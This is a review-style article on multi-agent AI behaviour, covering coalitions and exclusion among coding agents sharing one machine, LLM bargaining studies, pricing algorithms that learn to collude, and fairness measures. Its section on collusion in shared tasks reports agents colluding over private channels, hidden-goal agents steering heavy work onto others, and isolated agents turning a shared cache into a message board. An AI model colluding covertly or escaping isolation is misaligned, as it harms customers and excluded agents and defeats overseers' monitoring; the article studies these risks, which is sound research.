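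Garcia Segura and colleagues rewarded the shaper for the sum of both players' payoffs, but this was not enough to get a good outcome, because the shaper cooperated while its partner defected. Under that reward, cooperating earns the shaper more whatever its partner does, which gives it no incentive to withhold cooperation from a defector.

An agent that can shape what others learn may therefore teach them to cooperate or to accept a bad deal, depending on its own rewards and on whether its partner can shape it in return. Garcia Segura and colleagues point out that models that keep learning from their interactions could be vulnerable even to strangers who have no control over their training.

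Agents may also acquire this ability without any special update. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, the agents that moved from extortion to cooperation were trained by ordinary reinforcement learning and played half of their games against varied, fixed opponents. They learned to adapt because they had to work out what kind of partner they faced, and once they adapted, other agents could gain by shaping their behavior. The agents defected when the researchers removed the varied opponents or told the agents in advance what kind of partner they faced.

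### More than two agents

Two-player games can't show exclusion, because neither player can replace the other with a third agent.

Few experiments have used three or more trained language models. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines training in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form and break alliances. Its automated analysis found messages that framed alliances around a shared adversary and others that hid aggressive intentions. These patterns resemble the beginnings of exclusion, but messages alone don't show who was left out or how the allies divided their gains.

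Ali reports results for three bargainers, but those models received no training in the game. When the proposer saw how many groups would gain under each plan, agreements that benefited everyone rose from 6 to 31 out of 60. Nothing else changed, so some of the earlier failures came from not noticing the better plans.

Shaping does work in larger groups of small neural networks. Duque and colleagues tested Advantage Alignment in a game where seven agents pick apples that stop growing back if the agents pick too many. Five copies of the trained agent played with two greedy agents. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a greedy reference agent scores 1, the best copies averaged 1.63, while agents trained by a standard method averaged 0.94. However, any agent could pick apples without the others' agreement, so none could be left out of a coalition.

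For larger groups, *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) replaces the partner's advantage in the formula with the sum of everyone else's advantages, which would not by itself discourage exclusion. Suppose A proposes in the majority game, keeps 0.7, gives B 0.3 and leaves C with nothing. Against an average of 1/3, the advantages of B and C are −0.03 and −0.33, which sum to −0.37 after rounding. The sum would be the same if B and C received 0.15 each, so the added term gives A no reason to prefer a division that includes C.

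## Language-model agents negotiating over computing time and supply contracts

The models that Piche and colleagues trained on simple bargaining games became greedy. Most deployed language models have not been trained on the specific games they play, yet companies already use them to negotiate supply contracts, and coding agents increasingly share computers. Experiments from 2026 tested how such models bargain. In one, coding agents competed for time on a single machine, and some favoured their allies. In others, buyers and sellers got better or worse deals depending on which model represented them.

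### Five coding agents and one machine

Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, gave five agents separate programming tasks but only one machine to share. Each agent had to rebuild a program from its documentation and a working copy whose source code it couldn't see. An agent had to hold the machine to study the program, compile its own version or run tests. In the basic set-up, each agent had 25 minutes and 1,000 credits per task, and its remaining time and credits were private. When time ran out, it received a report on its performance and moved on to a new task with a fresh budget, for up to four tasks.

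The agents negotiated over the machine many times during each task:

1. Each agent that wants the machine declares which place in the queue it wants, how long it needs (at most 300 seconds) and how many credits it bids. It also gives its reasons.
2. Agents may send one another private messages. The recipient can reply or stay silent.
3. Each agent casts a ballot that ranks all the candidates. Its instructions tell it to rank mainly by bid, but no fixed rule forces it to.
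4. A scheduler gives out time on the machine in the agreed order. Every agent that gets a place pays its own bid, whichever place it gets.

An agent's deadline clock stops during negotiation but runs while the agent waits in the queue, so an agent placed late has less time to work. Its place depends on the other agents' ballots as well as its own bid.

Kumar and colleagues tested eight models and analysed more than 1,500 trajectories, each a record of an agent's work on one task. They counted several kinds of alliance, including exclusionary coalitions, in which an agent gives a slot to a favoured ally over a rival with a similar request in a similar situation. The table shows how often this and related behaviours appeared in one task, as a percentage of negotiation rounds.

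| Behaviour | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Other four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forming a coalition | 14% | 10% | 27% | 16% | none |
| Giving up a better option for a coalition | 11% | 1% | 6% | 9% | none |
| Exclusionary coalition | 2% | 3% | none | 6% | none |
| Trading favours across rounds | 19% | 13% | 18% | 21% | 4% in gpt-oss-120b |
| Yielding a place for the group's benefit | 5% | 7% | 3% | 6% | 4% in Kimi K2.6 |

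The other four models were Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, which are older or cheaper to run. They mostly used familiar scheduling rules, such as running the shortest job first.

### When an alliance excludes someone

GLM-5.3 agents formed the most coalitions, but the researchers recorded none that were exclusionary. An alliance can be harmless if it settles only ties between its own members. In one run, a GLM-5.3 agent gave way to another in round 3 in exchange for support at their next tie. In round 4, both bid 350 credits for 240 seconds, and the second agent kept the deal by ranking its partner first. A third agent had bid less and expected third place anyway, so the deal left it no worse off.

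The same deal would exclude a third agent that had an equal claim. Suppose three agents make identical bids for 120 seconds each. If they break ties at random, each waits an average of 120 seconds. If two allies always take the first two places, the third agent waits 240 seconds every time. After five such rounds, it has waited 600 seconds longer than it would on average with random tie-breaking, or 40% of its 25 minutes.

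This is milder than exclusion in the majority game because the outsider still gets a turn. It also doesn't necessarily reduce the group's total output, since the machine runs for the same 360 seconds in any order. Output falls only if the outsider loses more progress by waiting than the allies gain by going earlier.

Kumar and colleagues compare standing deals of this kind to bid rotation, in which colluding bidders take turns winning. When agents in their experiment avoid outbidding each other, any harm falls on the other agents in the queue. No seller loses money, whereas customers do when pricing algorithms collude.

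GLM-5.3 agents that remembered earlier rounds formed coalitions in 27% of rounds and traded favours in 18%, while those without this memory did neither. The agents without memory were also instructed not to act as though anyone had said anything in an earlier round, which may account for part of the difference. No exclusionary coalitions were recorded among GLM-5.3 agents even with memory, so the comparison can't show how memory affects exclusion. Every run had five agents, so the effect of group size is unknown.

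### Promises and concessions

Agents sometimes kept promises to their own disadvantage. One wrote that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment." The agent that honoured the deal in round 4 was less committed to it than its final vote suggests, since its messages in that round argued that it should go first.

In other experiments, agents have been less reliable partners. The models that Wyse and colleagues tested broke about a third of their non-binding promises. In *CooperBench*, where two coding agents add separate features to the same software, agents strayed from their commitments, and their average success rate was 30% lower than when they worked alone. Repeated meetings may explain some of the difference, because an agent that broke a promise in Kumar and colleagues' experiment could lose a partner's support in the next round.

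Agents also gave up their places to help others. In one GLM-5.2 run, the highest bidder offered 300 credits but let an agent that had bid 250 go first. That agent needed 175 seconds and had 175.7 left, while the highest bidder could wait and still finish with more than two minutes to spare. A third agent, which had also bid 250, needed 90 seconds and had 245 left. If the highest bidder had gone first for its 200 seconds, neither of the others would have had time to finish its planned work. By waiting, it gave one of them enough time.

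That concession relied on agents revealing their deadlines, which they had been instructed to keep private. Nobody could check these deadlines, so an agent could have moved up the queue by exaggerating its urgency.

Alliances weakened as runs went on, and agents increasingly tried to outbid one another. The experiment's design may have encouraged this. No agent finished its first task, and the report on each task included an instruction to abandon any strategy that had not led to a finished program. One GLM-5.2 agent later complained to another that rotation deals and late places had made them miss their deadlines on the previous task.

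### The value of a larger budget

In a separate test, one agent started each task with 1,500 credits while the others had 1,000. Among GLM-5.3 agents, the extra credits helped the richer one take first place in 34% of its rounds, compared with 20% if five agents had equal chances. But it spent them too quickly to keep its advantage. It took first place in 45% of its rounds while it had more than two-thirds of its budget left, and in 11% once it had less than a third left.

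GPT-5.6 Luna used the extra credits more effectively. Its richer agent took first place in 84% of rounds early on and still did so in 53% when it had less than a third of its budget left. While its budget was nearly full, its average bid was 1,136 credits, more than any rival could pay. The finding that a larger budget helps early but not late therefore applies only to the other model.

When all agents had equal budgets, no agent dominated. In tests of three models, the most successful agent took between 25% and 28% of first places. Kumar and colleagues do not report how often the same agent came last, which would be a better test of lasting exclusion.

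### How the researchers identified these behaviours

A language model read the agents' conversations and suggested more than 30 categories of behaviour, which the researchers narrowed to 21. Three language models then assigned rounds to these categories. One of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also among the models in the experiment.

Kumar and colleagues do not report how often the three judges agreed with one another or with human readers. This omission matters most for rare behaviours. If the judges mislabelled a few rounds in every hundred, those errors could account for all of the exclusion attributed to Opus 5 or Kimi K3, but would have much less effect on GLM-5.3's 27% rate of coalition formation.

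The categories also depend heavily on what agents write. An agent counts as forming a coalition when it explicitly describes a lasting arrangement, so the judges could miss an agent that favours a partner without mentioning it. Ballots would test for favouritism more directly. When two candidates made the same bid for the same amount of time, researchers could check whether an agent ranked its ally first more often than agents with no alliance did.

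Kumar and colleagues describe the alliances as spontaneous, but the software made them easier to maintain. The tool that condensed old conversations had instructions to keep conditional promises almost word for word, along with any agreed tie-breaking rules. The agents made these promises themselves, but they might have forgotten more of them without this help.

The researchers say they have not established whether these arrangements helped or hurt the group's results. To find out, they would have to compare its progress and missed deadlines with what a central scheduler could achieve.

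### What determines the split of a supply contract

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between a buyer and a seller. Each negotiation had only two parties, so the experiment tests how agents create and divide a gain, but not whom they exclude. Liang and Xu used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and grouped each company's models into flagship, mid-tier and baseline.

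The seller makes a product for 30 per unit, and the buyer resells it for 60. The buyer knows whether average demand will be 80 units or 40, while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment. If they don't agree within ten rounds, both get nothing. When demand is high, the best contract is for 80 units and creates an expected profit of about 2,160 for the two sides to divide.

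Model capability had the clearest effect on the size of the gain. When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, flagship models captured 98.9% of the possible profit before accounting for delay, mid-tier models 96.4% and baseline models 91.0%. Baseline models also accepted contracts that would lose money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-tier models and none for flagships. Most of these contracts involved GPT-4o-mini or Qwen2.5-14B, which do not reason before answering.

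*TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of 13 language models, suggests that missing information only partly explains weak negotiation. Telling GPT-4o-mini what kind of buyer it faced recovered little of the profit it was missing, and the model struggled to turn the information into better moves.

Capability also affected who got more when models from the same company negotiated. A GPT-5.2 buyer got 52% of the profit against a GPT-5-mini seller. With the roles reversed, GPT-5.2 got 65%. The stronger model therefore averaged about 59% across the two roles.

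**Provider** made a similar difference. The table compares these results with matches between the three companies' flagship models.

| Pair of models | First model's share as buyer | First model's share as seller | Average of both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini | 52% | 65% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max | 79% | 39% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 | 54% | 57% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max | 66% | 41% | 54% |

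Results from matches between copies of a model can overstate its strength as a buyer if it is a weak seller. When Qwen3-Max negotiated with itself, the buyer got 91% of the profit, probably in large part because the seller was weak. Qwen3-Max sellers kept only 27% on average against the other two flagships.

Liang and Xu conclude that a model's provider can matter more than its capability. Their evidence is limited because they treat the three flagship models as equally capable, although "flagship" mainly describes a model's place in its company's product range. When Qwen3-Max sold to the other flagships, the contracts captured only 92% to 94% of the possible profit, compared with more than 98% when it bought from them. Qwen3-Max may have been less capable at this task. The study doesn't identify what in a company's training caused the differences, and it doesn't include Anthropic's models.

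The prompt told both agents the buyer's and the seller's discount factors. When the buyer's factor was 0.4 and the seller's was 0.9, buyers got 40% of the profit. When the numbers were reversed, they got 71%. The theoretical equilibrium would have given buyers 13% in the first case and 91% in the second, so the models responded in the right direction but too weakly.

In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), models adjusted poorly to their bargaining power. Sellers with poor alternatives still opened with extremely high prices, and models often conceded more when they were in a strong position.

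According to Liang and Xu, four factors together explain only 15% of the variation in the buyer's share. Patience accounts for 90% of that explained variation, or 14 percentage points of the total, and capability accounts for 8%. The calculation leaves out the provider, so it can't show whether patience matters more than the choice of provider.

A firm can give its agent a discount factor that doesn't match its real cost of delay. As a buyer with a true factor of 0.9, GPT-5-mini earned an average of 234 more when the prompt gave it 0.7. As sellers with a true factor of 0.7, seven of the nine models did best when given 0.9. However, the experimenters presented these numbers to both agents as facts. In a real negotiation, a buyer might not believe a seller that claimed to be patient.

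Some outcomes also changed when agents could exchange only numerical offers, without conversation. GPT-5-mini buyers' share rose from 42% to 51%, while results for Google's mid-tier and flagship models shifted in sellers' favour. The overall differences between providers remained, so they don't depend only on persuasive language.

### A market with stronger and weaker agents

Stronger models also had an advantage when agents negotiated over real belongings. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold items for 69 of the company's employees. Each person received a $100 budget and told Claude what they wanted to buy or sell. The agents then negotiated without consulting the employees.

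Anthropic ran four versions of the market. Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone in two of them, while in the other two each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. People exchanged goods based on the deals from only one of the Opus-only markets, and they did not know which market was real until they had completed a survey about the deals.

For the same item, an Opus seller got an average of $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so these gaps were roughly 13% and 12%. In one case, the same broken bicycle sold to the same person for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku.

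People with Opus also completed about two more deals each, a large difference given that participants averaged about 5.4 deals in the real market. Opus may have found better trading opportunities and also negotiated better prices, so the price gaps might overstate its bargaining skill.

People did not seem to notice the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant that a deal was fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Among the 28 people who had a different model in each mixed market, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Asking users whether a deal felt fair may therefore not reveal that a stronger agent is taking advantage of a weaker one.

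Telling agents to bargain aggressively had little effect. Sellers who did this got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from higher asking prices. Buyers who gave such instructions did not pay significantly less. In Liang and Xu's study, by contrast, patience had a strong effect. The results may differ because that study's prompts gave both sides precise numbers, while Anthropic's participants mostly described a style to their own agent.

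The participants were volunteers from one company, and both models were Claude models. The results support a capability gap between one provider's models, but they don't show whether Opus would have had the same advantage over another provider's model.

### What these experiments can say about learning

None of these experiments changed a model's parameters in response to its bargaining results. They therefore show how models act in a new negotiation after general training, but not what the models would learn if developers rewarded them for winning.

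Kumar and colleagues' agents could adapt through their notes and reports. Between the first and last quarters of a run, the median winning bid rose from 350 to 625 credits for GLM-5.3 and from 300 to 875 for Kimi K3. The agents may have been following the advice to abandon strategies that had failed, although the rise resembles the drift towards greed under reinforcement learning. A developer could remove what the agents had learned by deleting their memory, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model itself.

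How agents adapted also depended on whether they could revise their bids during a negotiation. When they could, the share of cases in which they made or cited shared rules rose from 33% on the first task to 73% on the third. When their bids were fixed, it fell from 48% to 37%.

Comparing models can't isolate the effect of training either. Newer models formed more alliances, but they also differ from older ones in size and training data. GPT-5.6 Luna formed no alliances even when given more time to reason. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are similar in size and came out about two months apart, yet only the older one formed exclusionary coalitions.

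A prompt can also change how agents choose partners. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, had older models form groups whose members shared the gains equally. With ordinary prompts, 42% of the outcomes were stable, meaning no agent would have preferred to move to another group. A prompt that guided the agents through the choice step by step raised the share of stable outcomes to 73%.

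To test directly how learning affects exclusion, researchers could train agents in Kumar and colleagues' environment, reward each for progress on its own task, and measure exclusion before and after training. Mixing different models would make the test more realistic. Kumar and colleagues warn that if only the most advanced agents can form coalitions, people who use cheaper ones could be at a lasting disadvantage.

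## Pricing algorithms that learn to collude

When two sellers avoid undercutting each other, they gain at their customers' expense. This is collusion, and they can do it without signing a contract or exchanging messages. In simulations, pricing programs have learned to collude by trial and error.

### Two sellers and their customers

The best-known experiment is by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two sellers have similar products that cost 1 to make, and both set a price at the same time in every period. If they charge p₁ and p₂, seller 1 sells

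q₁ = w₁ / (w₁ + w₂ + 1), where w₁ = e^(4(2 − p₁)) and w₂ = e^(4(2 − p₂)).

The 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. The competitive price, which is the Nash equilibrium of a single period, is about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both sellers would charge about 1.93. The figures below follow from the formula. The customers' gain is what their purchases are worth to them minus what they pay.

| Prices | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit | Customers who buy | Customers' gain |
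|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both competitive (1.47) | 0.22 | 0.22 | 94% | 0.72 |
| Both monopoly (1.93) | 0.34 | 0.34 | 73% | 0.33 |
| Seller 1 undercuts (1.66 and 1.93) | 0.41 | 0.20 | 84% | 0.46 |

Both sellers prefer the monopoly price to the competitive one, but each can earn more in the short run by undercutting the other. The sellers' situation resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which their customers want them to defect because defection lowers prices.

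### How Q-learning sellers kept prices high

Each seller was a Q-learner, like the agents that learned equal splits in the ultimatum game. It could choose from 15 prices and remembered both sellers' prices from the previous period, so it had 225 situations to learn about. It weighted the next period's profit at 95% of the current period's. At first it chose prices at random, then did so less and less often.

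Calvano and colleagues measured the sellers' profit gain, where 0% means competitive profits and 100% means monopoly profits. The gain averaged between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning settings, and 85% in the setting they studied most closely. One common final price was 1.78, about two-thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. With three sellers the profit gain was 64%, and with four it was 56%. In early laboratory experiments, groups of three people rarely colluded without communicating, and larger groups almost never did.

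High prices alone don't establish that the sellers were colluding, because they might have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. To test this, Calvano and colleagues waited until learning had finished and forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. If both had been charging 1.78, the other seller responded by dropping its price to about 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the price cut reduced the discounted profits of the seller that made it, typically by 3% to 4%. The researchers concluded that the programs had learned to punish undercutting and then return to high prices.

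With moderate settings, learning took an average of 850,000 periods, or about eight years if prices change every five minutes. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel argue in *Artificial Collusion* that this is too long to matter to a firm. They also point out that the sellers used the same algorithm with the same settings and started at the same time, which in practice would suggest an explicit cartel agreement.

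### Language models that set prices

Language models don't need this long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 in the same market for 300 periods. In each period, each model received up to 100 periods of past prices along with its own sales and profits, then wrote notes for its next turn and set a price. The researchers did not give the models the demand formula or tell them that their competitor was a computer.

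The experiment compared two prompts, with 21 runs each. Both made long-run profit the top priority. The first added that the model should avoid anything that undermined profitability, and the second added that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Over the last 50 periods, both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. Prices were higher under the first prompt, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits came close to a monopolist's. The main findings also held for GPT-5.2 in February 2026.

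Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found lower prices, though the wording of the prompt still mattered. Under the first prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. Under the second, the average price was below the competitive price. A developer can't assume that any two language models will collude, and small differences in instructions can determine whether they do.

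Fish and colleagues also examined why the GPT-4 agents kept prices high. They restarted the runs from an early period, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose a price again. This raised its price by an average of 0.039, about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Inserting a plan to undercut the competitor lowered prices by a similar amount. Notes about avoiding price wars can therefore raise prices, although only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' original plans mentioned price wars.

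The models could communicate only through their prices. Fish and colleagues cite an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude.

### Which learners can collude

Nisan and Zerah (2026) asked in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* whether a designer could rule out this behaviour by choosing a suitable learning algorithm. Their answer depends on three ideas.

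- **External regret** compares a seller's actual profit with what it would have earned by charging the best single price in every period.
- **Internal regret** considers each price separately. It measures how much more the seller would have earned by charging, say, 1.7 every time it actually charged 1.9.
- A **dominated strategy** is one that earns less than some particular alternative whatever the other seller does.

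A learner minimises either kind of regret if its average regret per period shrinks towards zero. Many standard algorithms minimise external regret, but Nisan and Zerah prove that this doesn't rule out collusion. Their proof uses a market where production is free, customers always buy from one of the two sellers, and the competitive price is 2. Suppose both sellers charge 4 in five periods out of six and 20 in the sixth, switching together. Each earns an average of 3.33. A seller that instead charged the best single price, about 17, in every period would have averaged only 2.70, because it would have sold almost nothing when its rival charged 4. Neither seller has any external regret, although both always charge at least twice the competitive price.

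They do have internal regret. If one seller had charged 17 whenever it charged 20, its profit in those periods would have risen from 10 to about 16. A learner that minimises internal regret would find this improvement and start to undercut.

Nisan and Zerah then define a broader class of learners that can't collude in such markets. A domination-avoiding learner almost never chooses a price that some other price has beaten in nearly every period so far. In Calvano and colleagues' market, the highest available price is 1.97 and the best reply to it is about 1.68, so any price above 1.68 earns less than a price of 1.68 would, whatever the rival charges. If both sellers are domination-avoiding, they drop those prices. The best reply to the highest remaining price is then 1.56, so they drop prices above 1.56 too. The limit next falls to 1.51, then 1.49, and continues towards 1.47. A similar process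 eliminates prices that are too low.

With a finite list of prices, this process stops within two steps of the competitive price. The prices in Calvano and colleagues' list are about 0.04 apart, so domination-avoiding sellers would eventually charge at most about 1.55 in almost every period.

| Learner | Can two of them collude in this kind of market? |
|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights, follow the perturbed leader, EXP3 (all favour actions with high average rewards) | No |
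| Fictitious play (best reply to the rival's past prices) | No |
| Any learner that minimises internal regret | No |
| Any of the above, run separately for each of a finite number of situations | No |
| Some learners that minimise external regret | Yes |
| Q-learning that values future profits | Yes, in simulations |

Memory alone therefore doesn't make collusion possible. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners could collude because they also gave weight to future profits, so they could learn that a price cut leads to lower profits later. This foresight can raise customers' prices, but it can also protect a weak bargainer. In the ultimatum game, it let responders refuse low offers until they got an equal split.

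Ruling out foresight would also prevent some useful cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is a dominated strategy, so learners that avoid dominated strategies almost never cooperate, however often they play.

The result about prices assumes two sellers with equal costs and equally attractive products, the kind of demand described above, and a finite list of prices whose range includes the competitive price. It also assumes that both sellers avoid dominated strategies. Nisan and Zerah cite earlier work in which prices stayed high when only one seller minimised regret. Their theorem applies to the long run and doesn't establish how quickly prices fall. In their simulations of Calvano and colleagues' market, however, two of the algorithms in the table reached competitive prices within a million periods.

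### Punishment or incomplete learning?

Economists disagree about what keeps the Q-learners' prices high. Some think the sellers avoid undercutting because they have learned that it leads to punishment. Others think the sellers stopped experimenting before finding a profitable way to undercut.

The forced price cut is the best-known evidence for punishment, but Calvano and colleagues' results on foresight may be stronger. When they reduced the weight on the next period's profit from 95% to 35%, the profit gain fell from 85% to 16%, and up to 12 of those 16 percentage points could come from rounding to the nearest available price. Sellers with no memory, which can't punish anyone, also priced close to the competitive level. We would not expect collusion to depend so heavily on foresight and memory, which punishment requires, if poor learning were the whole explanation.

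Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, make the most thorough case for the other side. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the same market, then stopped the learning and tested how each pair behaved. They confirmed that a one-period price cut leads the rival to lower its price and is unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But they also found several results that we would not expect from a punishment strategy.

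- **Price increases had the same effect.** When the researchers forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, the other usually cut its own price, and both then returned to their earlier prices. In 89% of pairs, every possible starting point led back to the same price or cycle of prices.
- **Longer deviations paid.** The researchers calculated the most profitable plan against each seller's fixed behaviour. It raised discounted profits by an average of 17.5%.
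- **Cooperation depended on the partner.** When they paired sellers from different training runs, prices fell from 67% of the way to the monopoly price to 13%.

The objection about reactions to price increases is the weakest of these, because a punishment strategy can treat any departure from the usual price as a violation. The objection about the profitable plan is the most serious, because a threat that deters only a one-period price cut would not restrain a seller that could plan several periods ahead.

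Calvano and colleagues had reported that their sellers played close to their best responses, losing an average of only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe this figure covers only changes to a single move. Training length may also explain some of the difference. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs until their behaviour stabilised, as Calvano and colleagues had, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%.

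The two explanations are therefore partly compatible. The rival's reaction makes simple price cuts unprofitable, and a learner is most likely to try those. More complicated plans would be profitable, but the sellers stop experimenting before they find them.

The GPT-4 agents may be in a similar position. Fish and colleagues estimated how an agent's price responded to its competitor's. Under the prompt that led to higher prices, when one seller cut its price by 0.10, the other cut its own by only about 0.01 on average in the next period, and somewhat further if the first seller kept its price low. If both were charging the monopoly price and one permanently dropped to 1.66, this average response would lower the other's price by only about 0.05 in the long run. The seller that undercut would still earn about 0.39 per period instead of 0.34. The agents thus seem more concerned about price wars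 than the likely retaliation warrants.

Other pricing systems can produce high prices without threats. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows this for simple systems that estimate demand using an inaccurate model and then choose the price that looks most profitable.

Customers pay the same high price whichever explanation is correct, but the remedies differ. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) proposes detecting and dismantling punishment strategies, which would not help if the sellers don't use any. Pairing sellers with new competitors would disrupt a habit that works only within one pair, though perhaps only briefly. When Calvano and colleagues rematched their trained sellers, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, but the new pairs regained much of it in less than a tenth of the original training time.

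### Collusion inside shared tasks

Agents can also collude when their operator has given them all the same goal. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested language models on cooperative tasks such as assigning software jobs and transferring hospital patients. The agents discussed their plans, then each chose its own actions, and the group received a joint score.

The researchers gave two of the agents a private channel. They measured collusion partly by how far the pair's choices lowered the joint score from its normal level. For example, if two members take the easy jobs and the group scores 7 instead of its usual 10, the shortfall is 3. The researchers also had a language model check the messages for signs of collusion.

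Most of the nineteen models showed some tendency to collude once they had the private channel, without being asked to. In other tests, the researchers gave some agents a hidden goal. One such agent suggested that it and its partner steer the others towards heavy work and keep the lighter jobs. Agents also sometimes planned to collude but chose actions that did not harm the group, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Monitoring only messages would therefore raise false alarms, while monitoring only results would miss failed attempts.

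The evidence for unprompted collusion is harder to interpret. In one example, an agent privately told its partner which job it was taking and suggested that they avoid duplicating work, which looks like ordinary coordination. A lower joint score could also mean that the private conversation left the other agents less informed. It would be useful to check whether the two agents themselves gained when the group's score fell.

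Agents can create private channels without anyone setting them up. Kumar and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated turned a shared software cache into a message board. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Shi and colleagues as evidence that agents can collude in cooperative settings.

### Bargaining without offers

Colluding sellers need not exclude any of their peers. All four sellers in Calvano and colleagues' largest market could benefit from collusion, and a seller that didn't take part could also gain by charging slightly less than the others. Collusion within a shared task can still leave some agents worse off, as exclusionary coalitions among coding agents do.

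The sellers' prices determine how the gain is split, even though the sellers never propose a split. When Calvano and colleagues gave one seller lower costs than the other, the higher-cost seller got a disproportionate share of the gain. Maximising total profit would have required the higher-cost seller to sell less, and the sellers had no way to compensate each other with payments.

Moving from competitive to monopoly prices raises the combined profit of two identical sellers from 0.45 to 0.67. Each gets half, which is also its Shapley value in a game that includes only the sellers. This division can look fair, but it leaves out the customers, who lose 0.39 while the sellers gain 0.23. Customers can't make a counter-offer and can only refuse to buy. At monopoly prices 27% of them don't buy, compared with 6% at competitive prices, and these lost sales are why customers lose more than the sellers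 gain.

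## Consequences for fairness and collusion in cooperative AI research

The pricing programs cooperated well with each other, and their customers paid higher prices as a result. Researchers in cooperative AI, the field that studies how people and machines can improve their joint welfare, therefore have to ask whose welfare counts. The field's founders raised this problem in 2020. Researchers have since tested several remedies, but some of these work only if one owner controls all the agents.

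### What the field has said about outsiders

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) warn that agents that cooperate better benefit themselves but may harm everyone they exclude. For example, good reputation systems in anonymous markets make it easier for criminals to cooperate, and bidders can work together to rig an auction. Dafoe and colleagues define collusion as cooperation that undermines useful competition, as when students share answers in an exam.

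The skills that help agents cooperate also help them coerce. Understanding what a partner needs also reveals where it is weak, and an agent that can make credible promises can make credible threats. Developers can't simply remove the ability to coerce, because cooperation often depends on punishing agents that break agreements.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of AI agents into three kinds. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to act together. Conflict is any outcome among agents with partly different goals that could be improved for one without being made worse for another. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, whether or not a developer intended it. As a real example, the paper cites a study of German petrol stations that began using pricing algorithms in 2017. Margins rose by 28% in markets with two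 stations and by 9% across all markets with competition.

This scheme has no separate category for exclusion. When three agents split a prize 0.7, 0.3 and 0 under majority rule, the split does not count as conflict, because the third agent could gain only if another lost. It counts as collusion only if we have already decided that the first two agents should not have teamed up. The freight carriers' pair deal does count as conflict, because all three carriers could have done better. A researcher who looks only for conflict will therefore find wasteful exclusion but miss exclusion that only shifts gains from one agent to another.

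Hammond and colleagues discuss unequal treatment separately, warning of "agentic inequality", in which people with stronger agents outbargain people with weaker ones, and of small unfairnesses that add up across systems. If ten markets each exclude a third of agents, independently and at random, an agent has about a one in 59,000 chance of being excluded from all ten. If the markets all use the same criterion, the same third of agents is excluded from every market.

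### Why one measure of fairness is not enough

The table below shows invented results for five groups of three agents that bargain many times.

| Group | Shares in one game | Average total | Lowest average share | Worst realised share | Games missed by the most excluded agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pair | 7, 7, 0 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Changing pair | 6, 6, 0, with a random outsider | 12 | 4 | 0 | 33% |
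| Unequal trio | 5, 5, 1 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Equal trio | 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 0% |
| Quarrelling trio | 5, 5, 5 in half the games, otherwise nothing | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0% |

The fixed pair has the highest total, and the changing pair has the highest minimum average. The equal trio protects its members best in any single game. The exclusion rate is the same for all three trios, although one gives an agent only a tenth of what the other two get between them, and another fails to agree half the time. The average share across agents is the total divided by three, so reporting it would add no information.

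Dodwadmath and Maghsudi (2025), in *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe three common measures of fairness. Minimum welfare is the lowest expected return, and Nash social welfare is the product of all the expected returns. The generalised Gini function is a weighted average of expected returns that gives the most weight to the worst-off agent, here with weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. All three rank the changing pair first because they use expected returns, which do not register that one agent gets nothing in each game. The Gini function even ranks the fixed pair above the equal trio, with a score of 3.5 against 3.

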